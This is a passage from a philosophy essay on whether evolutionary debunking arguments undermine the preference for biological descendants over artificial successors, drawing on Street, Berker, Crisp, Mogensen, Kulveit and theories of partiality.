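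This objection depends on how people came to believe in universal benevolence. If someone inferred the principle from the thought that her own child's pain matters, her belief inherits any fault in that thought, which it wouldn't if the principle simply seemed evident to her when she thought about strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think the principle is evident in this way to people who reflect carefully, but many utilitarians may have reasoned from concern for their own families.

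According to Cosker-Rowland, the philosopher Folke Tersman suggests that Christian ethics may have deeply influenced impartial intuitions, so people with a Christian heritage might find the principle of universal benevolence obvious whether or not it is true. Tersman adds that debunking explanations are possible for moral judgments of every kind, so an argument meant to debunk only some of them threatens to debunk them all.

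Cosker-Rowland replies that a merely possible story doesn't threaten a belief, and this answers the general worry. But the Christian explanation is more than merely possible, since churches have preached love of strangers for centuries. Researchers could test it by checking whether people from cultures with little Christian influence find universal benevolence less evident. Even if they do, a Christian will deny that her upbringing is irrelevant to moral truth, just as a doctor denies that medical school is irrelevant to the truth about vaccines.

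Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, draws on Jonathan Haidt's theory that people make moral judgments by first reacting emotionally and then looking for reasons. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Haidt's work on people who can't defend their verdict on incest, but Andes notes that they don't discuss what his wider theory implies about benevolence. If Haidt is right, a utilitarian's conviction that everyone counts equally may also have begun as a feeling, such as compassion, with the arguments coming later.

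Andes's main objection is to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's claim that we discovered universal benevolence through reason. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, they count the ability to reject arbitrary distinctions and to understand self-evident moral truths as part of reason. But Sidgwick thought that reason supported egoism as well as benevolence. If reason can grasp moral truths despite our evolutionary history, egoists can claim to have used it too. Andes therefore thinks that debunking arguments can't give us reason to prefer benevolence to egoism, because they discredit both principles or neither. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian pluralism egoism and pleasure*, also judges the two equally vulnerable to debunking.

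The same point applies to descent. Derek Parfit imagined someone who cares about future agony unless it will happen on a Tuesday. We don't need biology to see that this is arbitrary. If descent is equally arbitrary, people should also be able to see that by reflecting. But some people still think descent matters after reflecting on it. A debunker who says evolution misled them must explain why it didn't also mislead her.

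Trusting only intuitions that are too new to have evolved doesn't solve the problem either. Singer distrusts people's reactions to close-quarters violence because those reactions probably evolved. *Famine, Affluence and Intuitions* (2018) objects that by the same reasoning, people should ignore the intuition to save a child drowning in front of them and trust the more recent intuition that they need not give to famine relief abroad. Singer is well known for arguing the opposite. The rule also wouldn't help anyone choose between Future D and Future S, because enthusiasm for artificial successors and opposition to them are both too recent to have evolved.

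### Can a debunker keep some moral beliefs?

Cosker-Rowland thinks that local debunking can avoid undermining itself, because the debunker only needs some moral beliefs that nobody has good reason to trace to a process that doesn't track moral truth. The philosopher Regina Rini had argued that the debunker must show that her own judgments have a reliable source. On Rini's view, the claim that evolution doesn't track moral truth is itself a judgment that needs a reliable source, the claim that this source is reliable needs another, and so on without end. This regress doesn't start if the debunker only has to lack good reason to doubt her judgments.

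Cosker-Rowland's first example is internalism, the view that people have reason to do something only if it serves a desire or aim of theirs. On this view, if someone doesn't enjoy classical music and going to a concert would do nothing else for her, she has no reason to go. Philosophers defend internalism on abstract grounds, arguing, for instance, that reasons for action depend on a person's aims in the way that reasons for belief depend on what she already believes. Thinking this would not have helped our ancestors survive. Selection is also unlikely to have favored the belief that people have reason to satisfy *all* their desires, because people already pursue what they desire, and some desires, such as a painter's wish to put his art before his family, are bad for reproduction. An internalist can therefore argue that evolution discredits the belief that people have reason to favor kin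 whether or not they want to, without discrediting internalism.

This is a good answer to the claim that local debunking *always* undermines itself, but it does little to undermine the descent preference. According to internalism, someone who deeply wants Future D has a reason to bring it about. The argument affects only the claim that people who don't care about descendants also have this reason. Internalism also implies that people who don't care how artificial beings fare would have no reason to choose Future S+.

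Externalists, who think that some reasons don't depend on desires, need a different set of beliefs. Cosker-Rowland supplies one using No Direct Stranger Concern, the assumption that selection would lead people to care about relatives and members of their own groups for their own sake, but to see reasons to help strangers only when helping them was advantageous. If so, selection didn't produce the intuitions that we should not assault strangers, should save their lives when we easily can, and should relieve their agony or hunger. People who find these evident can add the principle that if they have reason to treat one individual in a certain way, they have reason to treat everyone that way. Selection probably didn't produce this principle either. Together these beliefs make up a modest impartial morality, which externalists can keep while debunking partiality.

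This version also partly answers Kahane, because people may see directly that they should relieve a stranger's agony, without generalizing from their own case. But they probably wouldn't see this if they didn't think agony was bad, and evolution explains that belief whether the agony is a stranger's or their own.

Cosker-Rowland doesn't claim to know that No Direct Stranger Concern is true, but relies on it because critics of local debunking grant it for the sake of argument. It may well be false, because selection is imprecise and a general reluctance to hurt people might have been an easy way to stop our ancestors from hurting their families.

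The assumption is especially awkward for anyone debunking the descent preference. Descendants born 300 years from now are strangers in every respect except ancestry. Kin selection can explain concern for them only if care for close relatives spreads to individuals it didn't evolve to benefit. But care that spreads this far could also spread to strangers, and then selection would explain some of the impartial intuitions that were supposed to be safe from debunking. The debunker could reply that care spreads only to those whom people *think of* as family, which includes descendants and excludes strangers. However, people respond to baby-like features even in animals, so care doesn't seem to be limited to those they think of as family.

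### Debunking support for artificial successors

People who welcome artificial successors may also be influenced by something other than the truth. In the blog post *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit explains the appeal of such views by cultural evolution, in which some ideas survive and spread better than others. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but want to think of themselves as good, which creates cognitive dissonance. People may also grieve at the thought that human achievements will no longer matter. Believing that AI's replacement of humanity is desirable or inevitable eases the guilt and sadness, and lets the builders see themselves as heroes. Successionists can support this conclusion with familiar ideas, such as comparing favoritism towards humans to racism or calling AIs our children.

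Kulveit says he is explaining why these views may spread whether or not they are true. He also thinks they are "both false and dangerous", and he hopes that people who know about the pressure to adopt them will be better able to resist it.

In one respect, this debunking explanation is better than the one from kin selection. People can agree, whatever they think of artificial successors, that wanting to feel like a hero has no bearing on whether such successors would be good. It is harder to show, without taking sides, that kin selection has no bearing on whether descent matters.

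The causal claim is weaker, because Kulveit describes a plausible process but doesn't show how many successionists it has influenced. One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suspected that most successionists had never felt the fear or sadness they were supposedly escaping. If Kulveit is right, people who build AI should be more sympathetic to successionism than outsiders who know the same arguments. Critch's estimate of how many AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction doesn't settle this, because it doesn't compare them with outsiders.

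Another commenter worried that explanations like this could discredit almost any belief. Fear of an AI catastrophe, for example, might appeal to people because it makes them feel they know an important secret. Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help people predict or control anything, and almost no philosophers endorse the forms he discusses. He added that ethics is so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position. That warning is fair, but it applies equally to people who defend biological descendants.

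Kulveit's explanation also doesn't undermine support for artificial successors that is based on an argument. If dissonance made Shiller's conclusion attractive to some readers, they should check his premises more carefully, but the premises might still be true.

Kulveit also lists replies to successionists, including that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who tried to replace humanity would have to use force or trickery. An evolutionary explanation of that wish doesn't weaken the reply, because people can deserve a say even if their wishes are only preferences. But the reply doesn't count against Future S, where people freely choose to have fewer children.

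He also says that going extinct would betray the generations who struggled to bring us here. Cosker-Rowland calls this a backward-looking reason, one that comes solely from past actions, like a reason to keep a promise. Cosker-Rowland thinks evolution can debunk some of these reasons, because communities whose members believed in keeping promises for their own sake would have cooperated better. If that is correct, and if a debt to ancestors is similar enough to a promise, the debunking argument also applies to a defense of Future D that appeals to this debt.

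### Choosing between Future D and Future S+

An evolutionary explanation might weaken the belief in descent and the beliefs about wellbeing by different amounts. Consider the chooser who would give up 30 points of wellbeing per person for the sake of descent. Let *x* be her confidence that descent matters and *y* her confidence in the beliefs that favor Future S+. Suppose she multiplies each consideration by her confidence in it, which is one disputed way of dealing with moral uncertainty. She will then choose Future S+ when *ky* exceeds 30*x*, or

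*k* > 30 × *x*/*y*

If she is certain of everything, she switches at 30, and she still does if the debunking argument halves both *x* and *y*. If *x* falls to 0.2 and *y* only to 0.8, she switches at 7.5. If both fall to zero, the formula is undefined and, like Kahane's cult members, she has no reason to choose either future.

The debunker therefore needs grounds for lowering *x* more than *y*. She could argue that people are entitled to rely on their firmest convictions when they assess an evolutionary explanation, and that nearly everyone is convinced that suffering is bad. Kahane objects that this would protect partiality too. He is surely right about a mother's duty to her own child, but fewer people may have such a firm conviction about descendants ten generations away. But natural selection explains the belief that suffering is bad much better than it explains the descent preference,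 so if a good evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, the debunking argument counts more strongly against the belief about suffering.

Someone who prefers Future D can't use Kahane's dilemma freely either. Unless she gives descent absolute priority, she also thinks wellbeing matters, and presumably wants her descendants to have good lives. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the belief that suffering is bad, it discredits part of her own view too.

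Even if universal benevolence and the belief about suffering survive the debunking argument, Future S+ may not be better, because different beings live in it. Shiller's argument that this makes no difference relies on the intuition that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by heating the planet. But part of that intuition's force may come from the fact that the people who would suffer from the heat are our descendants. We could test this by asking whether it seems just as wrong to damage a planet that only artificial beings will inherit.

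## Could evolution have led people to a true belief about kin?

A belief that helped our ancestors raise children could also be true. Moral realists can accept that kin selection explains why people believe they should favor their relatives, and still deny that this discredits the belief. Some argue that whatever made it useful to care for kin also makes it right. Others say that people can see for themselves that it is right, or that the belief's evolutionary origin doesn't settle why people hold it today. These replies work better for a parent's care for a young child than for the choice between Future D and Future S.

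### Facts that make a belief both useful and true

Street thinks that if selection led people towards moral truths, as some realists claim, it must have favored true moral beliefs because they were true. In *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, the philosopher Selim Berker points out that selection could have done this in another way. For example, disgust at rotten meat probably spread because bacteria in the meat made people ill, and the risk of illness is also a good reason not to eat it. Our ancestors could therefore have reached the right view about rotten meat without any special ability to detect reasons.

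A third-factor account explains moral beliefs in the same way. It identifies a fact that

- helped to make the belief advantageous to our ancestors, and
- helps to make the belief true.

The fact makes the belief true without causing it to be true, just as the fact that you made a promise makes it true that you should keep it.

Berker finds an early version in a 1981 book by Robert Nozick, published 25 years before Street's paper. Nozick thought that ethical behavior increases inclusive fitness "through the very aspects that make it ethical". For example, helping one's children escape predators increases fitness because it keeps the children alive, which is also why most people think it is right.

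Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, tries to explain why people's moral beliefs would match the moral truths. He assumes that survival is good. Selection favored attitudes that helped our ancestors survive, so if he is right, people will tend to value things that really are good. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony, because the match doesn't depend on anyone having detected the moral truths.

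Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* starts instead from the premise that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Our ancestors evolved to enjoy nutritious food, sex and their children's welfare because those who enjoyed these things pursued them more eagerly and left more offspring. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good, many of those judgments are true, because evolution made these things good for people by making them pleasant.

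Skarsaune also considers the possibility that his premise is false and pleasure isn't good. People would then be wrong to think they have a reason to take aspirin for a headache, or to prefer a happy day at the beach to a boring one at the office. So many of their beliefs about what is good would be false that a skeptical conclusion would be correct. Realists can therefore accept that conclusion if pleasure isn't good, and avoid it if pleasure is good.

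Street had anticipated an appeal to pain. She argued that a sensation isn't a pain unless the creature that has it reacts against it, so the badness of pain depends on attitudes and can't be an example of the realist's independent truths. Skarsaune replies that realists claim only that moral truths are independent of people's beliefs or judgments, not of their likes and dislikes. A toothache that someone hates is bad for him even if he believes it isn't.

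### A baby's need for care

Skarsaune's account gives parents a slightly odd reason to look after their children. If a mother enjoys her son's welfare, her enjoyment gives her some reason to feed him, but his hunger seems a much better one. She would still have a reason to feed him if she were too depressed to enjoy anything.

A baby's dependence on its parents is a more promising third factor. Babies can't feed themselves or run from danger, so parents who thought they should look after their babies had more surviving offspring. The same helplessness gives parents a reason to provide care, since without it the baby will suffer and probably die. The belief that parents should care for their babies could therefore have spread because it helped babies survive, and be true because babies need the care.

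This account leaves out relatedness, the *r* in Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*. A baby's dependence makes the benefit of helping it, *b*, large, but *r* varies with whose baby it is. Suppose that a woman could save either her own baby or a stranger's, that either would grow up to have four offspring, and that saving it would cost her one. For her own baby, *rb* is 1/2 × 4 = 2, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favors saving it. For the stranger's baby, which is just as helpless, *r* is zero, so *rb* is less than the cost. A baby's dependence can make it true that the woman should help it, but putting her own baby first was advantageous because they were related.

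A realist can reply that two babies rarely depend on the same person to the same degree. The stranger's baby normally has parents, while the woman's baby may have nobody else. Her baby also knows her voice and would miss her. These facts support some favoritism towards her own child, and they would support it equally if she had adopted the child and *r* were zero. So the third-factor account defends much of what parents believe about their duties, but it relies on facts that usually accompany biological descent and does not show that descent matters in itself.

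### Does this assume what it should prove?

Street's first objection to accounts of this kind is that "a baby's dependence gives its parents a reason to care for it" is itself a moral judgment, which natural selection may also have influenced. Her original argument then applies to that judgment too, so the realist needs another account to defend it.

She also calls these accounts "trivially question-begging", because a realist who assumes that the moral views evolution encouraged are true can easily conclude that evolution encouraged true views. *moral lottery* (2011), a blog post, quotes her comparison with someone who insists that they won the New York Lottery but has no independent reason to think so. People could have ended up with countless coherent systems of values, and realists who say they can simply see that theirs is a true one are in the same position.

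This objection might seem to discredit eyesight as well, because nobody can check that their eyes are reliable without relying on their senses. Street tries to avoid this result by distinguishing two ways of defending perception. The first is to say "There are six chairs here, and evolution gave me the ability to see that, so my eyesight is reliable," which explains nothing. The second, better defense also relies on perception, but it explains why accurate perception would have been useful. Objects can injure animals or feed them, so animals that perceived objects accurately were more likely to survive. Street thinks third-factor accounts are like the first defense.

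Berker thinks they are more like the good defense, because they combine several specific claims into an explanation. But he doubts that even that defense gives us a reason to trust our eyes. He imagines finding a book of unknown origin that describes an unfamiliar period of history. Halfway through, he reads that people carefully checked such books and destroyed the inaccurate ones. This gives him no reason to trust the book, since the story comes from the book itself. Berker concludes that we may be unable to show that our most basic abilities are reliable without relying on them, and that this is as much a problem for perception and reasoning as for ethics.

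Berker's answer is convincing against someone who doubts all moral beliefs, but it doesn't entitle a realist to assume whatever moral claim would be convenient. He thinks evolution may have pushed people away from the truth about some things, such as whether incest is inherently wrong, and towards it about others, such as whether pain is something to avoid.

In a dispute with a local debunker, it matters which moral claims both sides accept. Someone who rejects the descent preference because she cares about everyone's wellbeing already agrees that a baby's hunger is a reason to feed it, so a parent can use that claim against her without begging the question. The chooser who prefers Future D can do the same only if the debunker also recognizes the third factor in the chooser's account as a reason.

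### Dependence in Futures D and S

Most of the facts that support a parent's care for a young child don't distinguish Future D from Future S:

| Fact | Parent and young child | Futures D and S |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The child will suffer or die without care | Both populations depend on what people do now, but nobody now alive can look after them in person |
| Responsibility for their existence | The parents usually brought the child into the world | People now alive start the process that leads to either population |
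| Familiarity | The child knows its parents and would miss them | Neither population ever meets anyone now alive |
| Biological descent | Usually present, but absent if the parents adopted the child | Present only in Future D |

If anything, the artificial beings are more dependent, because their makers decide much of what they will be like. A duty to give them good lives would be a reason to make them well, as people have done in Future S.

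Descent itself remains a possible third factor, but it is hard to see how it meets either condition. First, it would have to have made concern for remote descendants advantageous, but our ancestors could do almost nothing for descendants ten generations later except raise their own children well. Second, it would have to give the chooser a reason to prefer Future D, which is what the debunker disputes.

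The chooser might say that the relevant fact is the continuation of a family line. Selection favors traits that keep lines going, and perhaps it is good for lines to continue. But Shiller and Danaher would deny that a biological line has this value, so Street's complaint about question-begging is fair here. The same problem arises if the chooser uses Enoch's premise that survival is good. Nobody dies early in either future, and civilization survives in both, so the premise favors Future D only if "survival" means the survival of a biological line.

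Skarsaune's account doesn't help her either. The thought of descendants may please her, and this pleasure is good for her while it lasts. But she gets it from *expecting* Future D, whether or not Future D comes about after her death. Her neighbor may get just as much pleasure from expecting Future S.

She also can't argue that everyone would be badly mistaken about what matters if she were wrong about descent. A large part of ordinary morality would be false if parents had no reason to feed their children, but she can keep nearly all of her other beliefs, including those about her own children, if descent in itself gives nobody a reason. Skarsaune accepts that evolution may have misled people in more peripheral areas, where he thinks its influence is weaker, and a view about the tenth generation seems to belong to one of these areas.

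### Is it self-evident that we owe more to our own children?

People may not need an account of how evolution led them to the truth if they can recognize the truth directly. They can do so if a claim is self-evident, meaning that they can know it is true just by understanding it properly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer follow Sidgwick in treating universal benevolence as self-evident. But Sidgwick thought it "certainly not" self-evident that parents have a greater duty to their own children than to anyone else whose happiness "equally depends on our exertions".

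That last condition removes the best reason parents usually have for putting their own children first, because Sidgwick is asking about a case where another child depends on us just as much as our own does. Someone can agree with him and still think that parents should normally look after their own children, since those are usually the children who depend on them.

Crisp (2025) calls Sidgwick's claim "somewhat remarkable" and strongly suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject it. If defenders of benevolence can appeal to self-evidence, so can people who believe in favoring kin. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that a duty to favor one's children might be justified, but not merely by a strong feeling that it is right. Crisp agrees and says the same is true of universal benevolence.

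Crisp is also unpersuaded by their suggestion that thinkers in many traditions, including Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism, have converged on benevolence. He objects that these traditions mostly base duties on people's roles or on returning favors, which is far from Sidgwick's impersonal principle. An egoist could equally point out that these traditions allow or even require some self-love.

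This makes the two sides more evenly matched, but it doesn't show that either principle is self-evident. Many people who reject Sidgwick's claim may be thinking of everyday life, where children depend most on their own parents. To test whether kinship itself seems to matter, they would have to imagine two equally needy children, equally attached to them, only one of whom is biologically theirs. Some people would still feel sure that they owe more to their biological child, but others, perhaps including many adoptive parents, would not.

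Crisp also offers egoists a comparison with arithmetic. Mathematical ability is useful, but nobody thinks its usefulness undermines the belief that 7 + 5 = 12. Perhaps the usefulness of a bias towards oneself doesn't undermine egoism either, and the same could be true of favoring kin. But arithmetic is useful largely because it is correct. A hunter who sees seven wolves and then five more enter a wood may come to harm by expecting only ten. By contrast, believing that one should favor one's children would help them survive whether or not the belief was true.

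### Crisp's doubts about identity

Although Crisp argues that people can legitimately claim that partial views are self-evident, he has become less confident in principles that depend on *who* benefits. He compares two choices. In the first, both options involve the same injustice, but one produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person could deny that there is a reason to choose the happier option. In the second, either he or another innocent person will do better, and nothing else differs. Here he is more inclined to suspect that evolution has influenced his preference for himself.

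To explain the difference, he imagines two planets. The rational beings on one are willing to sacrifice something valuable for no reason, while those on the other give no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves. The wasteful beings seem to him more open to the charge of irrationality. He concludes that value is a firmer basis for rational judgment than identity.

Crisp is discussing egoism, but parents who put their own child first also care about identity, namely whose child it is. A parent of a young child can usually avoid Crisp's doubt by pointing to the child's need for that particular parent. The chooser can't do this, because Futures D and S contain the same amount of wellbeing and differ only in whose descendants live in them. If descent matters, she has a reason to give up the extra value in Future S+ for Future D, but whether it matters is the point in dispute.

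He also doubts that there are lasting selves, and now takes more seriously the Buddhist view that there may be only moments of consciousness that belong to no self. If this were true, biological reproduction would still take place, so Future D would still contain descendants. But it would be hard to make sense of an agent-relative reason to favor *my* descendants if there were no "me" for it to refer to.

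Crisp's most general doubt is about disagreement. He thinks philosophers should suspend judgment when they find that others who are just as able and well informed disagree with them. They can't stop their own view from seeming true, but they should stop believing that it, rather than some rival view, is true.

This advice affects the chooser much more than parents. Almost everyone agrees that parents should care for their young children, even if they disagree about why. But thoughtful people disagree about artificial successors, so on Crisp's view the chooser shouldn't treat the importance of descent as self-evident, and Shiller shouldn't be certain that descent is irrelevant. Crisp would have them spend less time trying to convert each other and more time examining each other's positions.

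### Why a belief evolved and why people hold it now

A debunker may explain why a belief spread without explaining why a particular person holds it. Biologists distinguish a trait's ultimate causes, which lie in its evolutionary history, from its proximate causes, which operate during an individual's life. Ernst Mayr drew this distinction and used bird migration as an example. One ultimate cause of migration is that the birds' ancestors found more food or better weather by migrating. The proximate causes include whatever prompts a bird to leave today, and both explanations can be correct.

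Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, imagines an island where a spear-maker called Giol gives his spearpoints a new shape because he finds it beautiful. The shape is also unusually deadly, so his people conquer their neighbors. Ten generations later, everyone on the island uses spearpoints like his, and craftsmen still make them that way because they find the shape beautiful. The design spread because it was deadly, but an anthropologist who discovered this would be wrong to conclude that beauty has nothing to do with why craftsmen make it.

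Moral beliefs could have a similar history. Perhaps caring for children spread because parents who did it left more descendants, while each parent cared for their children because they recognized that they should. Nozick suggested something like this in 1981. Mogensen (2015), quoted in Levy and Levy's *The Debunking Challenge to Realism* (2016), says that debunkers who ignore this possibility "are confusing proximate and ultimate causes". *Tracking the Moral Truth* defends the related view that natural selection doesn't track moral truth but individual organisms may have evolved the ability to do so.

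Mogensen's point shows that a debunking argument can't rely on ultimate causes alone. It doesn't show, and he doesn't claim, that anyone recognizes moral truths. Levy and Levy add that ultimate causes can still be evidence about proximate ones, since people inherit their psychology from their ancestors. They imagine learning that a species of thrush began migrating when the climates of North and Central America were much more alike than now. It would then be unlikely that the birds were rigidly programmed to fly south, and more likely that they responded to differences in climate. Similarly, if we inherited moral tendencies that selection gave our ancestors without regard to truth, our moral beliefs probably don't track the truth either.

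This version of the argument is only probabilistic, and Levy and Levy see a weakness in it. Evolved traits can be flexible. A fruit fly's eye normally has about 1,000 light-receptor cells, but about 1,100 if the fly develops at 15°C and 750 if it develops at 30°C. Evolved moral tendencies may also respond to people's surroundings, and in the right surroundings people might correct their judgments to bring them closer to the truth.

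Parents feed a child when it is hungry, comfort it when it is frightened, and do less for it as it learns to look after itself. Whatever its evolutionary history, their concern responds to the child's needs, and those needs are reasons to act. This helps the realist, because it is some evidence that parents hold their beliefs about kin partly for good reasons.

The chooser's judgment may be flexible too. She might drop an objection to Future S when she learns that its artificial beings are conscious and happy. But once she knows that wellbeing is equal, her preference can respond only to descent. She may be recognizing that descent matters, just as Blake, in Cosker-Rowland's example, may have judged the data on their merits despite the hidden cues. This possibility isn't enough to justify her belief if she has good reason to think that an unreliable inherited tendency is influencing her.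 Her better defense is that nobody has shown that her preference about distant generations comes from such a tendency.

Mogensen doesn't think realists are safe from every evolutionary argument. Vertical tails work well for fish, but whales have horizontal ones because they descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down. He argues that if people's moral outlook likewise reflects accidents of their ancestry, this can undermine their moral beliefs, because beings with another ancestry might have disagreed with them.

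A parent's duty to a helpless baby holds up fairly well against this argument. Intelligent beings whose young could look after themselves from birth might never have thought of such a duty, but they could still understand why a baby that will die without its parents needs their help. But beings whose ancestors released their eggs into the sea and raised whichever young they found might see no reason to care whose descendants inherit the world, and the chooser couldn't persuade them by pointing to a need that only the inhabitants of Future D have.

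## Do the reasons for favoring one's family extend to distant descendants?

The debunking argument succeeds only if nothing besides an intuition adequately supports the belief that descent matters. Many philosophers think parents have good reasons to favor their own children, and they defend those reasons without mentioning evolution. If the same reasons applied to descendants born 300 years from now, the chooser who prefers Future D would no longer need her intuition to support that preference.

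The reasons for favoring one's family may not extend to distant descendants. The philosopher Richard Arneson observes that most people think morality requires partiality towards one's children and friends, but that partiality towards extended kin, fellow clan members or compatriots is more controversial. Remote descendants are even less familiar to us than most of these people.

If parents are right to favor their children, whether the chooser may favor distant descendants depends on *why* parents are right. To compare the possible explanations, imagine that she has a daughter and has helped raise a conscious robot, which lives with the family. Three centuries later, one human will be descended from her and another will not.

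*The ethics of partiality* (Lange 2022), a survey of the debate, distinguishes partiality that morality permits from partiality that it requires. Spending an afternoon with a friend when you could do more good elsewhere is an example of permitted partiality. Required partiality can involve large sacrifices. For example, you might have to risk your life to save your own child from a river, but not to save a stranger.

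Lange describes three main explanations of partiality, which appeal to people's projects, their relationships, or the individuals they love. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* illustrates them with an example from the philosopher Simon Keller. Two houses are on fire, with your parents in one and two strangers in the other, and you have time to save only one pair. On the projects view, you save your parents because they are *your* parents; on the relationships view, because they are your *parents*; and on the individuals view, because they are Mike and Jean.

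### Projects

Bernard Williams thought that some of a person's projects give her life its meaning and partly make her who she is. On the project view, she may therefore pursue them even when she could do more good some other way. A project involves sustained activity, which rules out mere wishes but includes raising a daughter or a robot.

The family line can be a project too. A woman can make it one by spending years tracing her ancestors, keeping the family's letters and saving money for great-grandchildren she won't meet. Simply picking Future D when a philosopher asks her is not enough to make it a project.

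The main objection to this view is that projects explain permissions better than duties. A parent may not give up on a child the way a drummer may give up the drums. Lange mentions the reply that *joint* projects can create duties. This would explain a duty between relatives who had agreed to keep the family line going, and someone who dropped out might let her cousins down. But she would not have let down her descendants, because they were never part of the agreement.

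Partiality usually leaves someone worse off. In what Lange calls the distributive objection, A and B become friends and put each other first, so C gets less help than before. No one is in C's position in the choice between Future D and Future S+. If people choose Future D, the artificial beings who would have been better off never exist, so they can't complain that anyone passed them over. This makes it easier to defend choosing Future D as permissible, although someone who accepts Shiller's principle about future wellbeing will still think the choice wastes something valuable.

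### Relationships and shared history

Other philosophers think that a relationship itself gives people reasons to favor each other, and Niko Kolodny has tried to explain which relationships do this. In an example of Kolodny's that Brewer-Davis describes, one traveler gets help from many people along the road and owes each of them thanks. Another gets the same help from a single companion and has an open-ended reason to care about that companion. Since the amount of help is equal, Kolodny concludes that a history shared with one person matters in a way that scattered encounters don't.

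Brewer-Davis objects that he doesn't explain why shared history matters. Any one of a hundred coffee breaks with a friend may be trivial, so it is puzzling that together they create a reason. She thinks shared history matters because people who spend time together influence each other, and this influence connects them psychologically.

On either account, the chooser has a special reason to care about her daughter, and probably about the robot too. But she shares no history with anyone born 300 years from now, and they can't influence her, though she can influence them. The *thought* of having descendants may change how she lives, but it would do so even if, unknown to her, the line was going to die out.

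Kolodny also thinks people can have reasons for solidarity because they share a history with the same thing, such as working on a cure for cancer. This could connect people who never meet, so a chooser who is a cancer researcher might feel solidarity with researchers in the distant future. But an unrelated human or an artificial being who did that research would have as strong a claim to her solidarity as a descendant who did it, and a stronger one than a descendant with no interest in medicine.

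In *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, Brogaard (2023) argues that only loving relationships create special duties. She first tries to show that these duties aren't just general duties, such as keeping promises, applied to people we happen to know. In her example, Xander has promised one of his two identical cars to his wife and the other to his building contractor. Both have an essential meeting the next day, but someone steals one of the cars. Brogaard thinks that his promise to his wife excuses him from keeping his promise to the contractor, but not the other way around. Since he made the same promise to both, the relationship must explain the difference.

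She also argues that a family tie isn't enough without love. Felix can get out of giving a talk by telling the organizers that his mother is in the hospital, but not if he adds that he put her there by poisoning her coffee. According to Brogaard, his excuse works only because it implies that his visit would benefit his mother and that this matters to him.

This example proves less than Brogaard needs, because nobody benefits from a visit by their poisoner. A better example is a mother who longs for a visit from a son who doesn't care about her. Many people would say that he should go anyway. Brogaard could reply that the son owes his mother gratitude for raising him, but then the duty comes from what she did for him, and a remote descendant has done nothing for the chooser.

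Brogaard holds that two adults have a loving relationship only if each deeply wants to promote the other's interests and respect the other's values. A young child doesn't have to return the love, so remote descendants need not be excluded because they can't love the chooser back. But she also says that special relationships are based on a shared history, and that the desires involved must treat the other person as irreplaceable. The chooser doesn't know who will live in Future D and would be just as satisfied if entirely different descendants were born, so she can't regard any of them as irreplaceable.

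Even a parent's relationship with their own child may justify only some kinds of favoritism. The political theorist Adam Swift and his coauthor Harry Brighouse argue that parents should be free to have the interactions that make family life valuable, but that they have no general license to advance their children's interests. Their argument would protect reading to a child at bedtime more clearly than leaving her a fortune. Nobody can read to a child who will be born in 300 years, so people today could favor such a child only in ways that the argument doesn't protect.

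### The people we love

Keller thinks we have reasons to favor our parents or children because of their value as individuals. Strangers may be just as valuable, but our relationship with someone makes their value a reason for *us* to act. He adds that a loved one's attention can be a special good that others can't provide, as when a frightened child wants her father rather than an equally kind stranger.

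This view fits what people seem to have in mind when they help someone they love. A father who runs into a burning house is thinking about his son, not about fatherhood. Lange's main worry is that the view seems to imply that strangers have no claim on us at all.

The chooser's descendants and the artificial beings in Future S will all be valuable individuals, but she has no relationship with either group that could make their value a special reason for her to favor them. A descendant might be touched to learn that her ancestors wanted her to exist, and an artificial being might be equally touched to learn this about its makers.

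### Is a biological tie enough?

None of the theories so far relies on biological descent, but some philosophers think it matters in itself. Beverley discusses a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a sperm donor has given up his rights to a child and plays no part in the child's life. The child needs bone marrow to survive, and the mother asks the donor for his. Many people think he should agree. McMahan takes this to show that the biological relation gives the donor some responsibility, since he has never acted as a parent. Beverley lists Kolodny among those with a similar view.

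This is the best case for the importance of descent alone, but the donor differs from a stranger in two other ways. He helped create the child, and he may be one of the few people with suitable marrow. We can separate these facts from descent by imagining a laboratory technician who creates a child from strangers' cells and later turns out to be a good marrow match. Descent may add to the donor's responsibility if he still seems more responsible than the technician, but not if the two seem equally responsible.

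Even then, the case wouldn't support choosing Future D. The donor's responsibility is to save a child who already exists, and nobody thinks it obliges him to father another. Similarly, if people have special duties to their remote descendants, they might be required not to poison the rivers those descendants will drink from, but it would not follow that they must make sure they have descendants.

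### The utilitarian account

Utilitarians count everyone's wellbeing equally, but most still think parents should put their own children first in everyday life. *The Special Obligations Objection*, an introductory article on utilitarianism, explains why. Close relationships keep people healthy and motivated, and children need adults who are devoted to them. The philosopher Robert Goodin treats special duties as general duties divided among particular people. Children as a group do better when each has particular adults in charge than when everyone interferes in every child's upbringing. If parents fail, other people have to step in.

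If a parent can save either her own child or five others, utilitarians think she should save the five. But the love that leads her to save her own child is a good thing for parents to have. Parfit called acting wrongly out of such love blameless wrongdoing.

Goodin's explanation depends on parents being nearby and knowing what their children need. A descendant ten generations away could have up to 1,024 ancestors in the chooser's generation, and none of them is better placed to look after her than anyone else. Dividing responsibility by ancestry might also leave descendants worse off. Parfit imagined two parents who can each either help their own child a little or help the other's child more. Suppose these benefits are 1 and 3. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's own child gets 1 more if she helps that child, but if both parents do this, each child gets 1 instead of 3. Families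 who save only for their own descendants, and spend nothing on protecting the climate, could likewise leave their great-grandchildren worse off.

Utilitarians might still encourage people to care about their descendants if this led people to look after the planet. They would have no such reason to encourage choosing Future D over Future S+. But if that choice came from the love that makes people good parents, utilitarians might consider it another case of blameless wrongdoing.

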